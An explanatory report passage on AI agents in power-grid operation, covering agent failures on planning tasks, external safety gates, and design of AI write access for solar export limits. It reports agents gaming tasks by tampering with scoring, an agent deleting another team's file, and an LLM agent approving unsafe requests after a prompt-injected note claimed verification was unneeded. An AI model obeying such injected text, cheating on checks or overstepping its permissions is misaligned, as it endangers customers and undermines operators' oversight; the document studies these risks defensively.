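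The paper's example shows how an error can enter after the calculation. The agent reported that the 118-bus grid had 4,242 MW of demand but only 3,868 MW of generation, which is impossible on a working grid where all customers have power. It flagged the mismatch but still rated the solution 7.2 out of 10. The agent counted 53 generators, while the paper lists 54 for this grid, so it probably left one out of the total, and the calculation itself may have been correct.

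### A test on grids of up to 100,000 buses

Real grids are much larger than these test cases. Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*, built a typical agent from the designs in published research and tested it on simulated grids of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 buses. They gave it six planning tasks of increasing difficulty:

1. Find every bus that could supply a new 100 MW customer.
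2. Check whether a new generator at each bus could supply enough reactive power.
3. Add a 50 MW customer and test the loss of each nearby element.
4. Find the smallest safe amount of spare generation for any single loss.
5. Repeat the third task for the loss of two elements at once.
6. Do the same and propose remedies.

Each of the two LLMs attempted every combination ten times, for a total of 480 runs. The agent solved only the first two tasks, and only on the two smaller grids. There, the OpenAI model succeeded in all 40 of its runs and the DeepSeek model in 30 of its 40, so 70 of the 480 runs succeeded.

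DeepSeek's ten failures on the small grids began when the model left out the new customer's reactive power. The agent detected the error and tried again with the correct value. But the software that stored earlier results ignored reactive power when it compared requests, so it treated the corrected request as a repeat and returned the old answer.

The tests on larger grids failed because of the software around the LLM. The program copied the whole network for every bus it tested, so the computation grew roughly with the square of the number of buses, and a grid 100 times as large needed about 10,000 times as much. The network description also became too long for the LLM to process at once. A newer version can do the first two tasks on 10,000 buses but still runs out of memory at 100,000.

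The agent failed the harder tasks because it lacked suitable tools. On the third task, the OpenAI model used up to 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text an LLM processes) working out what counted as a loss and which elements were nearby, and never sent any cases to the power-flow program. Control rooms routinely do this work with dedicated contingency analysis software, which tests thousands of single losses in one run.

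Most of these faults can be fixed, and a stronger LLM might write the missing tools itself. The study tested planning, not live control, so it is poor evidence of what AI can never do. A more worrying finding for operators is that when the agent went beyond its instructions, for example by recommending the cheapest solution, its advice did not match the power-flow program's results, even when those results were correct.

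### Why some engineers want more autonomy

People can't respond fast enough to some disturbances, such as the final voltage rise in Spain in 2025. Kroposki's plan for future control rooms calls for automation "especially in emergency condition". But a fast response doesn't require AI, because relays already act within fractions of a second. The voltage control that investigators recommended for Spain is also automatic, and it is much easier to test than a learned controller.

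The flood of alarms is a better reason to have AI advise operators than to let it send commands to equipment. A program that groups 1,000 alarms into a few probable causes helps the operator without sending any command.

The number of devices is a harder problem. If China's 20.4 GW of adjustable capacity consisted entirely of 5 kW units, there would be about four million of them, and a person approving one command every five seconds would need about 236 days to reach them all once. An operator can instead approve a total, such as a 500 MW reduction, and have a program divide it among the devices. The program then has write access to every device, but a person still decides the size of the total change.

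Swissgrid's advisory tool did little good while operators had no time to use it. When decisions are frequent and small, asking operators to approve each one can take more of their attention than the tool saves.

### Why others want AI only to advise

Serious grid failures are rare, so a program's training data may contain none. If a certain failure occurs on average once in 10,000 hours, a 10,000-hour record (almost 14 months) has a 37% chance of containing no example. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) lists extreme cases outside an AI system's training data among the main obstacles to its use, along with a shortage of grid data that utilities are free to share.

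Simulators can supply more examples, but only of failures that their designers thought to include, and Europe had never had a blackout caused by excessive voltage before April 2025. Human operators face the same problem. FirstEnergy's operators, for example, had never practised for an emergency on a simulator. But a person who realises that something is wrong can phone a neighbouring utility when the screen is confusing.

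Accountability is a separate objection that better training data would not remove. Gao told Dialogue Earth that Chinese law can't assign responsibility for an AI tool's errors, so grid companies use AI mostly to assist with decisions. Choi asks how AI would fit into a system in which NERC certifies human operators. The economist Zhang Shuwei gave Dialogue Earth the example of a grid that has 800 kilowatt-hours to meet a demand of 1,000. Somebody has to go without the other 200, and Zhang argued that deciding who should do so is a value judgement that better prediction can't settle.

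A person in charge provides less protection if they usually defer to the machine. Suppose a program misses one dangerous outage request in 50, and a reviewer working alone misses one in ten. If the reviewer examines every request independently, only one dangerous request in 500 gets past both. If the reviewer looks only at the requests the program flags, at least one in 50 gets through. That is better than the reviewer alone, but the reviewer no longer catches what the program misses. FirstEnergy's operators made a similar mistake in 2003 when they took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing had happened.

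American grid organisations still mostly favour AI that advises operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes AI in the Texas control room as a source of insights and recommendations for operators. At the 2026 panel, EPRI's Vikas Singhvi described a future control room where AI could also act, but with a person involved and manual control preserved.

Singhvi and Kroposki disagree most about emergencies, when people are slowest relative to the disturbance and a learned program has the fewest examples to learn from. Swissgrid's autopilot instead handles imbalances, which occur every day and so provide plenty of data. If it activates too much energy, it or an operator can usually correct the error with the next activation.

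## Experiments that check an AI agent's commands before they reach the grid

A wrongly opened breaker, unlike a surplus of balancing energy, can cut off customers before anyone notices the mistake. In 2026, several researchers therefore tested gates, which are checks outside the AI that must approve a command before equipment receives it.

All the tests used simulated grids. The gates reliably stopped commands that their calculations showed to be harmful. They were much less reliable when the data behind those calculations were false, because an ordinary gate often relies on the same measurements as the agent it checks.

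### A simulation before every command

TwinGridShield, a prototype published in August 2026, handles each command from an LLM agent in three steps:

1. The agent must choose from a closed list of command types. It can operate a switch, change the output of generators or disconnect customers.
2. A network twin, which is a computer model of the grid, starts from the current measurements and calculates the state that the command would produce.
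3. The gate releases the command only if that state belongs to the safe set, meaning that it meets every limit the designer has written down.

The release rule can be written as:

release a only if a ∈ A and f(x, a) ∈ S

The proposed command is a, the closed list is A, the measured state of the grid is x, the twin's prediction is f(x, a), and the safe set is S. In the prototype, a state counted as safe if the network stayed connected, no line exceeded its rating, and generation and load shedding stayed within set bounds.

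In the example of the city with three 400 MW lines and a demand of 750 MW, suppose an agent asks to open one line. The twin predicts 375 MW on each of the other two, and the gate releases the command. If one line is already out of service, the same command would put 750 MW on the last line, so the gate blocks it. The prototype did not check the new state against the N-1 rule, so it would release a command that left the city one failure away from a blackout.

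The rule guarantees that no unsafe command gets through, but only on three assumptions:

- The measurements describe the real state of the grid.
- The twin, including its list of lines and their ratings, matches the real equipment.
- No command can reach the equipment without passing through the gate.

MISO's software did not meet the first two conditions in 2003, when its model still included lines that had gone out of service. A gate that checked commands against that model could have approved opening a line that the grid needed.

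The developer tested TwinGridShield on a standard 14-bus grid, using a random generator instead of an LLM to propose commands. The developer set the generator to choose an unsafe command 84% of the time, so its 421 unsafe proposals in 500 trials don't show how often a real LLM would propose something dangerous. The gate released none of the 421. But the same model of the grid determined which commands counted as unsafe and which ones the gate released, so this result confirms only that the program followed its own rule.

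A more informative trial made the real grid differ from the model. The table shows how often the gate then accepted unsafe commands.

| Size of the error | Load measurements too high or too low by up to this much | True line ratings this much below the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Errors in the load measurements did less damage than wrong ratings because some were too high and others too low, so they partly cancelled out. The wrong ratings were all too high. If the city's lines could carry only 320 MW each, the gate would still approve 375 MW, 17% too much. Ratings can be wrong without an attack. In 2003, FirstEnergy and PJM used emergency ratings for the Sammis-Star line that differed by almost a fifth.

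The prototype also used a simplified calculation that covers real power but not voltage or reactive power, so it could not have detected a voltage rise like the one that blacked out Spain and Portugal.

### Rules that an LLM cannot bypass

A gate can also check whether an agent has permission to act, without predicting what the action would do. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested this with four real LLMs on a model of the Greek transmission network. Software outside the LLM enforced four rules:

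- The agent may use only the tools on a fixed list.
- It may take only a limited number of steps per request.
- It may not do anything with effects outside the analysis unless the operator approves.
- Every number in its answer must come from the results of the grid software.

Of the 118 test tasks, 14 were attempts to break the rules. Some used prompt injection, placing text in an AI's input that the AI wrongly treats as an instruction. Others involved false claims about the user's authority or attempts to reuse an old approval. The software enforced the rules in all 1,416 runs. When the researchers removed it and ran one of the LLMs alone, the LLM acted without waiting for approval in all 45 runs that required it. Enforcement took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, a negligible delay for an operator.

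These results are good evidence that permission rules belong outside the LLM. They don't show that the approved actions were right, because a test program took the operator's place and approved the proposals automatically. In three runs, the LLM proposed an action on one power line when the task called for two. The software correctly held each proposal for approval, but a human operator would have had to notice that the second line was missing.

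The rule about numbers has a similar limit. It stops an LLM from inventing a voltage, but if a meter reports a false voltage, the software passes it on as a genuine result.

### Repairs that take more than one step

A gate that allows a command only if it would leave the grid in a safe state can prevent an agent from repairing a grid that is already outside its limits. Suppose two lines are overloaded and each needs a separate command to relieve it. Either command alone would leave one line overloaded, so the gate rejects both commands and both lines stay overloaded.

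*SiLR* (2026) measured this effect on a simulated local network. LLM agents attempted 24 scenarios five times each, and every scenario needed more than one command. With a gate that required a safe state after each command, the agents repaired the network in none of the 120 runs.

A gate could instead add up all the overloads and accept any command that lowers the total. With the best gate of this kind, the agents succeeded in 96 runs. But the total can fall even when a command overloads a line that was within its rating. If only line A is overloaded, by 20%, a command that leaves lines A and B each overloaded by 9% lowers the total from 20 to 18. In one of the hardest scenarios, this kind of gate let a line at 212% of its rating rise to 282%.

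The gate proposed in *SiLR* checks each line separately and accepts an incomplete repair only if the command overloads no additional line and makes no existing overload materially worse. With this gate, the agents succeeded in all 120 runs. Grid-Agent, the system from Toronto and Concordia, uses a looser rule that undoes steps that cause new overloads but does not limit how far an existing one can grow. With that rule, the agents succeeded in 113 runs. In a separate test of 120 harmful commands that concentrated the overload on one line, the looser rule accepted 11 and the line-by-line gate accepted none.

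Attempts to mislead the LLM did not defeat the line-by-line gate. In 60 runs, researchers gave the LLM malicious instructions, false readings or orders to stall, and none of the runs led to harm or to a false report of recovery. The gate did not receive this text, because it took the state of the network directly from the simulator. A gate in a real control room has only measurements to work from, and they may be the same ones the agent uses.

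### When the agent and the gate share false data

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) examined what happens when those shared measurements are wrong. The study simulated a feeder, the local lines that carry power from a substation to customers, using a standard 123-bus test network with 26 solar units that had a combined capacity of 8.13 MW.

Aggregators, which are companies that manage groups of solar units, asked for permission to export more power. Exports raise the voltage on a feeder, and the voltage had to stay at or below 1.05 times its normal value. All 1,654 requests would bring the voltage near this limit.

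Xia avoided the circularity of the first TwinGridShield trial by hiding the feeder's true state from the gates. The gates received only measurements and the utility's records, which could be wrong, and a separate evaluation used the true voltage to judge each decision.

In the main attack, an intruder falsified the data that solar units reported through cloud platforms, the kind of system in which Forescout had found vulnerabilities. In a typical case, the largest change to any reported voltage was only about half a percent. Few other instruments measured the same parts of the feeder, so the state estimator had little to compare the false readings with.

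The ordinary gate combined a digital twin of the network with standard tests for bad data. It approved 95% of the unsafe requests during the attack, but would have rejected 99% of the same requests if it had received untampered data.

An illustrative case shows how the attack works on the gate. Suppose the true voltage at a house is 1.046, the false data lead the estimator to 1.038, and the twin predicts that the request will raise the voltage by 0.008. The ordinary gate calculates:

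1.038 + 0.008 = 1.046, which is below 1.05, so it approves the request

A smart meter at the house gives the true starting point:

1.046 + 0.008 = 1.054, which is above 1.05, so a gate that uses the meter rejects it

An LLM agent that takes its estimate from the same software will also conclude that the request is safe. Its agreement with the gate adds no assurance, because both relied on the same false input. This is a common-cause failure, like the Yorktown's 27 terminals reading the same bad value.

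Xia's alternative gate gets its own evidence. After the ordinary gate has approved a request, the alternative gate reads four smart meters at the points where the twin predicts the largest rise in voltage. It then applies this test to each one:

meter reading + predicted rise ≤ 1.05

If all four pass, the gate usually allows a small part of the request as a trial and checks whether the voltage responds as predicted. Under the same attack, this gate approved 3.1% of the unsafe requests, and none of those went more than 0.5% above the limit.

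When the gate instead picked the points with the highest estimated voltage, the meter check approved 15% of unsafe requests rather than about 3%. The rate was higher because an intruder who can lower the estimate at a dangerous point can keep the gate from picking that point.

### Why wider margins and better estimates did worse

The table compares several ways to strengthen the ordinary gate. The middle column covers requests under attack, and the last column covers requests with untampered data and correct records.

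| Gate | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Network twin with tests for bad data | 95% | 3% |
| The same with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Asks the solar units for their readings again | 94% | 3% |
| Checks whether smart meters fit the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Adds the predicted rise to smart meter readings | 3.2% | 21% |
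| The same, followed by a trial | 3.1% | 22% |

A safety margin lowers the limit that the gate applies. With a margin of 0.5%, the limit falls from 1.05 to about 1.045, so the gate would reject the request with the false prediction of 1.046. But an intruder who knows the margin can lower the estimate a little further. The margin also blocks some safe requests, such as one that would actually bring the voltage to 1.047. In the study, a margin of 1% blocked every safe request and still let through more than a fifth of the unsafe ones.

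Asking the solar units again failed because the intruder controlled the answer. Checking whether the meter readings fitted the estimated voltage was only partly effective, because smart meters have errors, typically about 0.3% in the study, and a small false change can pass as meter error. The more successful gate discards the estimated voltage and recalculates the result from the meter readings.

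Feeding the meter readings into the state estimator worked much worse than using them directly, because the estimator then weighs genuine readings from four meters against false readings that it treats as similarly accurate. In the typical case, the meters removed only 16% of the error. In the example, they would move the estimate from 1.038 to about 1.0393. Adding the predicted rise gives 1.0473, so the gate still approves the request.

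Xia compared the two methods at settings meant to reject the same share of safe requests. The estimator with the added meters approved 31.9% of unsafe requests, and the direct check approved 8.4%. The direct check approved more unsafe requests here than in the table because its setting was loosened to reject fewer safe ones.

The estimator improved to 10.4% when it gave all the solar data much less weight, and its difference from the direct check was then not statistically significant. But this weighting requires the utility to decide in advance which source to distrust and then recalibrate its tests for bad data. The direct check is also easier to audit, since an engineer can verify it with one addition per meter. When the intruder controlled only one aggregator's data, the estimator that gave less weight to solar data approved fewer unsafe requests than the direct check, because more untampered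 readings were available to expose the false ones.

### The price of rejecting safe requests

The independent gate rejected 22% of safe requests, mostly because of errors in the smart meters. If a request would bring the true voltage to 1.048 and the meter reads 0.003 too high, the gate calculates 1.051 and rejects it.

This happened mainly near the limit. The meter check alone rejected 56% of safe requests that would end within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those that would end between 0.75% and 1% below it. In normal operation most requests should end further from the limit, so the 22% probably overstates how often safe requests would be rejected. A utility could use the meter check only for requests that would end near the limit, and pass those it rejects to an operator instead of refusing them outright.

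When the gate reads more meters, it approves fewer unsafe requests but rejects more safe ones. With one meter it approved 19% of unsafe requests under attack, and with 16 it approved 0.2%. Its rejections of safe requests rose from 11% to 37%, because each additional meter is another chance for an error to cross the limit. More accurate meters reduce both kinds of mistake. When Xia reduced the meters' lasting error from 0.5% to 0.1%, the meter check's unsafe approvals fell from 4.0% to 1.4% and its rejections of safe requests fell from 36% to 9%.

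### Attacks adapted to the gate

The results so far come from attacks that were designed to defeat the ordinary gate. A determined intruder would study the gate in use, so Xia also used new cases to test attacks adapted to each gate. These attacks got 87% of unsafe requests past the independent gate.

The meter readings were independent, but the predicted rise still depended partly on data from the solar units. Xia changed the twin to calculate the rise from the output limits the operator had set. An intruder who controls only the solar data can't alter those limits. The success rate fell to 20%, and the change barely affected predictions in normal operation.

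On the same new cases, attacks aimed at the ordinary gate got 11% of unsafe requests past the corrected independent gate. This is more than three times the 3.1% in the main test, so the lower figure is not a reliable estimate of the gate's general error rate. The gate was better at preventing larger violations. Adapted attacks got 1.7% of the requests that would have gone more than 0.5% above the limit past the gate, compared with 43% for the estimator with the added meters.

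The 20% also applies only to the attacks that Xia tried. A more resourceful intruder might do better. But the simulated intruder knew the gate's settings and which meters it would read, and real intruders may not know this.

### Claude models with and without a checker

On 4 November 2026, Xia gave the same kind of decision to three LLMs from Anthropic: Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Each worked as an agent that could run the state estimator and the twin, read up to 12 smart meters and try part of a request. It could then approve the request in full or in part, reject it or pass it to a person.

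Xia expected the agents to fail the same way as the ordinary gate, because they had the same estimate and twin. The table shows how many unsafe requests led to a voltage above the limit when no gate checked the decision. The script in the first row trusted the estimate.

| Decision-maker | False solar data | False solar data and a misleading note | Wrong phase records | Safe export allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
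| Simple script | 29 of 29 | 29 of 29 | 13 of 23 | 100% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 29 | 2 of 29 | 4 of 23 | 73% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 29 | 1 of 29 | 1 of 23 | 76% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 23 | 68% |

The agents did much better than expected. They read smart meters in 89% to 100% of runs without being told to. When the readings were higher than the estimate, they reduced the request, rejected it or passed it on. Neither the attack nor a subtler version of it caused any violations.

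The test made this easier because every tool showed where its data came from and the agents could request meter readings. An agent that receives only a finished estimate has nothing to compare it with. The agents were also cautious, allowing 68% to 76% of the safe export, while the independent gate allowed 96% when it checked the trusting script.

The note in the table was a prompt injection from an aggregator, stating that verification was not required. After reading it, Haiku approved two unsafe requests without checking any meters. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters, all of them next to the solar units that had made the request. Those readings did not protect the feeder, because the twin predicted the largest rise elsewhere.

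Written instructions could not reliably replace the gate. Xia put the rules for checking meters into the agents' instructions, and no agent fully approved an unsafe request during an attack, though one partial approval by Opus took the voltage 0.04% above the limit. With wrong phase records, however, Haiku's violations fell from four to one, while Sonnet's rose from one to four and Opus's from none to two. These numbers are too small to show that the instructions helped one model or harmed another. A script that followed the written rules exactly still let 6 of the 23 unsafe requests through, because rules short enough to fit in a prompt were cruder than the gate's statistical tests.

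When Xia applied the independent gate to decisions the agents had made without it, the gate caused no violations and prevented seven, including all three that had followed the misleading note.

### Voluntary and mandatory checks

The next day, Xia let Haiku and Sonnet call the independent gate as a tool, referred to here as the checker. In the voluntary version, the simulated grid carried out whatever the agent decided. In the mandatory version, it carried out an approval only if the checker had verified the exact export limits being approved. Xia ran each model 298 times in each version.

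Haiku called the checker in 93% of the voluntary runs and in 91% of those with the misleading note. Sonnet called it in all of them. Making the checker mandatory did not reduce the number of violations, which rose from 10 to 12 out of 164 unsafe decisions for Haiku and from 11 to 14 for Sonnet. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

Requiring agents to consult the checker made no measurable difference because almost all the remaining violations came from unsafe export limits that the checker had verified as safe. The earlier test showed the gate preventing violations because that test compared it with agents that had no checker.

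A mandatory check still protects against an agent that would skip a voluntary one. Xia ran a script that never called the checker. The script caused 72 violations when checking was voluntary. When checking was mandatory, it caused none but also exported nothing. The agents' good behavior in these tests may not hold for another model, a later version or a more persuasive note. Requiring the check reduced the safe export that Haiku and Sonnet allowed by only 5 and 2 percentage points, respectively, and neither reduction was statistically significant.

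### Wrong phase records

Most of the checker's mistakes came from errors in the utility's records. A feeder usually has three live wires, called phases, and a typical house connects to one of them. Voltage can differ between phases, so a solar unit may push one phase above the limit while the others stay well below it.

Suppose the records place a solar unit on phase A, but it feeds phase B. The twin adds the unit's power to the wrong phase and predicts almost no rise on phase B. The smart meters don't fully solve this. Their readings are independent of the solar data, but the gate uses the same records to decide which phase each meter measures, so a wrong record can cause errors in both the prediction and the check.

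When the phase records were wrong and there was no attack, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests. Adding the meter check reduced this to 28%. Adding only the trial reduced it to 21%, because the trial tests how the real feeder responds instead of relying on the twin's prediction. Adding both reduced it to 12%. The trial alone was almost useless against the false solar data, because the attack had falsified the starting voltage but not the response to a change, so the trial went as predicted.

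Other errors in the records did less damage. When the twin had the wrong electrical properties for a line, the combined gate cut unsafe approvals from 24% to 10%. When the records said a solar unit would help control the voltage but that function was switched off, the gate cut unsafe approvals from 12% to 3%. These percentages apply only to cases in which a record was already wrong, so they don't measure how often a utility would approve an unsafe request in daily work.

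A larger trial is better at exposing unsafe limits but also riskier. Of the export limits that the checker verified for the agents with wrong phase records, 44 of 135 were unsafe after a trial of a quarter of the request, compared with 1 of 119 after a trial of half. The cases themselves may explain part of this difference, since the checker presumably used the smaller trial where there was less room below the limit. A quarter of the request often changed the voltage so little that the change was hard to distinguish from noise in the meter readings. But half of an unsafe request might itself exceed the limit, so the trial has to count as part of the action.

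Blakely, Reno and Feng (2019), in *Spectral Clustering for Customer Phase Identification Using AMI Voltage Timeseries*, estimated that the utility's model had the wrong phase for 9% of customers on a real feeder. If each of the 26 solar units in Xia's network independently had a 9% chance of a wrong phase record, the probability of at least one error would be 1 − 0.91²⁶, or about 91%. The error rate on other feeders may be quite different.

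Even correct records can go out of date when crews repair storm damage or move customers between phases. In *Distribution System Model Calibration for GMLC 3.3.3*, Reno and Blakely (2023) describe ten customers who appeared to move from phase A to phase C together at 11 p.m. on 6 August 2016, probably because of maintenance. They also note that engineers often consider models of local networks too inaccurate to trust for planning. A gate needs a model at least as accurate as planning requires, because the commands it approves take effect at once.

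Smart meters can help correct the records. The voltages of customers on the same phase tend to rise and fall together, so software can group customers by comparing their readings over time. On one feeder of about 800 customers, the method flagged six records as wrong with high confidence, and the utility's staff confirmed all six on site. A later version checks for changes as new readings arrive. It identified the phase of 40% of customers within eight days and 99% within 20 days, according to Reno and Blakely. A gate could therefore use a wrong record for days or weeks after a crew moves a customer to another phase.

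### From simulated feeders to real ones

Xia's results come from one feeder, and all the close calls were beyond a single voltage regulator, where half the solar capacity was connected. For each request, the simulation modeled the feeder in one steady state before the decision and another after it. On a real feeder, clouds pass and customers switch on appliances while the gate is still collecting evidence.

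Reading a smart meter on request takes minutes. That is fast enough for deciding how much solar power to allow over the next hour, but far too slow for a cascade like the one in Spain in 2025. The independent gate therefore suits planned changes but not such emergencies.

The violations in this study were also much less serious than a blackout. Many of the voltages counted as unsafe were only a fraction of a percent above the limit. The study can show that a gate approved a command it should have rejected, but not how often such an approval would damage equipment or disconnect customers. The experiments on the transmission network were no closer to real operation, since TwinGridShield was tested on a network with only 14 buses and Mylonas and colleagues used a simplified model with 35.

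The evidence about LLMs is even narrower. All three models came from one company, each condition had only 50 cases, and Xia had designed the tools. One misleading sentence changed some decisions, so small differences in wording or tools could change the results in other setups. The attacks also did not adapt to the agents' behavior. An intruder who knew that Sonnet tended to read meters close to the solar units could exploit this.

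The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, a system that could examine some of these differences. The department developed it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to test LLMs and agents in power systems and other OT. A conventional benchmark gives different LLMs the same fixed tasks. Stormbreaker can also change the instructions, the tools or the simulated equipment one at a time and measure the effect. It can also make a scenario steadily harder until the agent fails.

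Such tests would still depend on how well the simulation matches the equipment. Xia proposes testing with larger feeders, conditions that change over time, realistic communication delays and physical inverters connected to the simulator. Physical inverters would be especially useful for testing the trial step, because they would show how real equipment responds when a gate releases only part of a command.

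## How to engineer write access for an AI system

In South Australia, software already sets how much solar power thousands of homes may send to the grid. The network company, SA Power Networks, offers new solar customers either a low fixed export limit or a flexible one that it changes remotely. Flexible limits range from 1.5 kW (zero in some places) to 10 kW per phase, according to SA Power Networks' *Solar Flexible Exports*. The company's software calculates these limits from the capacity of the local network and sends them out 24 hours ahead in five-minute steps, according to IEEFA's *How rapid implementation of flexible exports could maximise rooftop solar* (2024).

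Suppose an AI takes over calculating the export limits for one local network with 600 solar homes. The voltage may rise above its maximum if the AI sets the limits too high, and solar power goes to waste if it sets them too low. Operators can correct most of these mistakes within minutes, so setting export limits is a sensible first function for an AI with write access.

### One command and no credentials

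The AI needs only one command, which sets the export limit of a listed home to between 1.5 and 10 kW for a stated period. It cannot disconnect a home, replace an inverter's software or change a protection setting, because its command list does not include those actions.

Only the gate holds the credentials that make equipment accept a command, and the AI can only send it proposals. *TwinGridShield* (2026) separates the AI from the gate in this way, and its gate rejects proposals with unknown targets, missing fields or numbers outside the permitted range before it calculates anything about the grid.

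*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives similar advice from Argonne National Laboratory, where LLM agents operate X-ray instruments. It warns against relying on an agent to enforce physical safety limits, and recommends capping the rate of commands, logging every call and letting operators override the agent immediately. While an agent acts, no other program should control the same equipment. Otherwise, on the solar network, a second program could change the limits after the gate had checked the AI's proposal, and the check would no longer apply.

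These restrictions would matter less if agents could be trusted to do what their instructions intend. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring. It reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios, which was 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) relays Gray Swan's figures for other models: 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest rate; 4.1% each for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5; 50.9% for Grok 4.7; and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

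*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up shared storage and deleted a file another team was still using. An AI told to keep the voltage down could similarly cut every home to 1.5 kW when the network had room for more.

An AI that sets new export limits every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so even a rate of 0.8% would mean about two bad decisions daily. Gray Swan's rates come from a very different task, so they don't predict how often an AI would misuse export limits.

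Instructions not to cheat reduce cheating but don't end it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested such instructions on 22 models doing cybersecurity tasks. The strictest wording cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning. The true rates may be higher. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its own counts of cheating as lower bounds, because the program that looks for cheating can miss it.

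Keeping the credentials in the gate also makes the AI easier to replace, because the safety argument is about the gate. However, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used way of certifying such gates violates the conditions under which that argument still holds for a new AI. On the solar network, the argument would fail if engineers had tested the gate only with the kinds of commands the old AI tended to propose.

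### Limits the AI cannot change

Some protection has to work even when the gate is wrong. An inverter can measure the voltage at the house and reduce its output when the voltage is too high, whatever export limit it has received. Relays can disconnect a faulty line. The company's protection engineers are responsible for these protection settings, and neither the AI nor the gate should be able to change them.

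The gate also enforces a fixed limit, set by the engineers, on the homes' total exports. If all 600 homes exported 10 kW each, the lines would have to carry 6 MW. If the engineers calculate that the network can take 3 MW on the day of lowest demand, the AI may divide 3 MW among the homes but cannot raise the total.

The engineers must also check low exports. Xia counts a request as safe only if the voltage stays between 0.95 and 1.05 times its normal value. Stopping exports from home batteries on a winter evening could push the voltage below that range.

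### Small steps, checked at the meter

Suppose the AI proposes raising the limit from 3 to 5 kW at all 600 homes, which would add up to 1.2 MW. The gate makes the change in stages:

1. It saves the old limits where the AI cannot alter them.
2. It raises the limit at 20 homes and reads their smart meters to see whether they obey it.
3. It extends the change to 150 homes and compares the rise in voltage with the network twin's prediction.
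4. It continues if the results match. Otherwise it restores the old limits and alerts an operator.

Twenty homes are enough to test whether equipment follows commands, but not to test the twin. If the full change should raise the voltage by 0.8%, 20 homes raise it by only 0.03%, which a meter with 0.1% random noise can't detect. With 150 homes, the rise is 0.2%, and averaging 16 readings cuts the noise to about 0.025%. If clouds arrive during the trial, the homes can't use their higher limit, so the gate should treat an unchanged voltage as an unfinished test, not a pass.

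The gate has to read meters because a confirmation from the solar equipment's network is weak evidence that a command reached the home. Under CSIP-AUS, the Australian rules for communication between utilities and solar equipment, a company's cloud server can report a command as received even when the server has no contact with the home (BSGIP, *CSIP AUS v1.2 explainer*, 2025).

Equipment often fails to follow commands, too. In August 2024 the Australian company Energy Queensland lowered its customers' export limits in three five-minute tests and examined their smart meter data. *Learnings from CSIP-AUS Testing for Dynamic Connections* (Bletchly, 2025) reports that 43% of homes with flexible limits and working communications exported more than the limit allowed. This figure doesn't show by how much they exceeded it, and some units may still have been reducing their output because the tests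 were so short.

A rollback works only at homes where the equipment applies it. If equipment at 43% of the 600 homes failed to apply a lower limit, the gate would control only 342 homes. The gate should therefore count any home that has failed a test as exporting as much as its equipment can produce.

### Caps on how many homes change at once

Small changes can disturb the whole grid if many local networks make them at once, just as Virginia's data centres disturbed the grid when they disconnected at the same moment. SA Power Networks (2025) reported 27,000 customers with flexible exports. If all of them cut their exports from 10 kW to 1.5 kW at once, the grid would lose about 230 MW, or 15% of South Australia's average demand of 1.5 GW.

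A cap on the number of homes per step, n, follows from the largest change the grid can absorb in that time, C, and the change at each home, ΔP:

n ≤ C / ΔP

If the grid can absorb 50 MW in five minutes and each home changes by 8.5 kW, the cap is about 5,880 homes per round. Changing all 27,000 homes then takes five rounds, or roughly 25 minutes. The gate also needs an hourly cap, since an AI could otherwise make a large change through many small ones.

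The gate can't cap changes that happen without a command. When a home loses its connection, its equipment eventually returns to a default limit, and a widespread internet failure could cause this in thousands of homes at once. CSIP-AUS therefore requires a gradual return. At the standard rate of 16.67% of rated power per minute, a 10 kW inverter takes about five minutes to fall to 1.5 kW. But when Bletchly's team cut the connection in a laboratory, the equipment dropped to its minimum instantly. Utilities need to test for this sudden drop before they connect a new model of inverter.

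### A watchdog for the AI and the alarms

A watchdog is a separate device that raises an alarm when an expected signal does not arrive. Every minute, it should give the AI a small problem with a known answer and send a test event through the alarm system. Checking only that a program is running isn't enough, since FirstEnergy's alarm program passed that check in 2003 while it was stuck.

If either response is still missing a minute later, a horn sounds in the control room. The horn has its own power supply and stays silent only while it receives a signal from the watchdog, so it also sounds if the watchdog fails. The operators learn of any of these failures within about two minutes.

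Equipment can keep carrying out an AI's scheduled commands after the AI has stopped. CSIP-AUS equipment must be able to store at least 24 scheduled commands, which cover two hours if each lasts five minutes. This storage lets homes follow a good plan through a short outage, but it also allows a bad plan to continue.

CSIP-AUS ranks sets of commands by priority, so the company can reserve a higher priority for its operators and let them override the AI at every home they can reach. Homes they can't reach need schedules that become more cautious towards the end. BSGIP recommends this so that output doesn't jump when thousands of schedules run out together. Such schedules also limit how long a bad plan can do harm.

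### A simple controller that can take over

After the watchdog or an operator stops the AI, something else must set the limits. The simplex architecture pairs a complex controller that engineers can't fully verify with a simple one that they can. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts a list.

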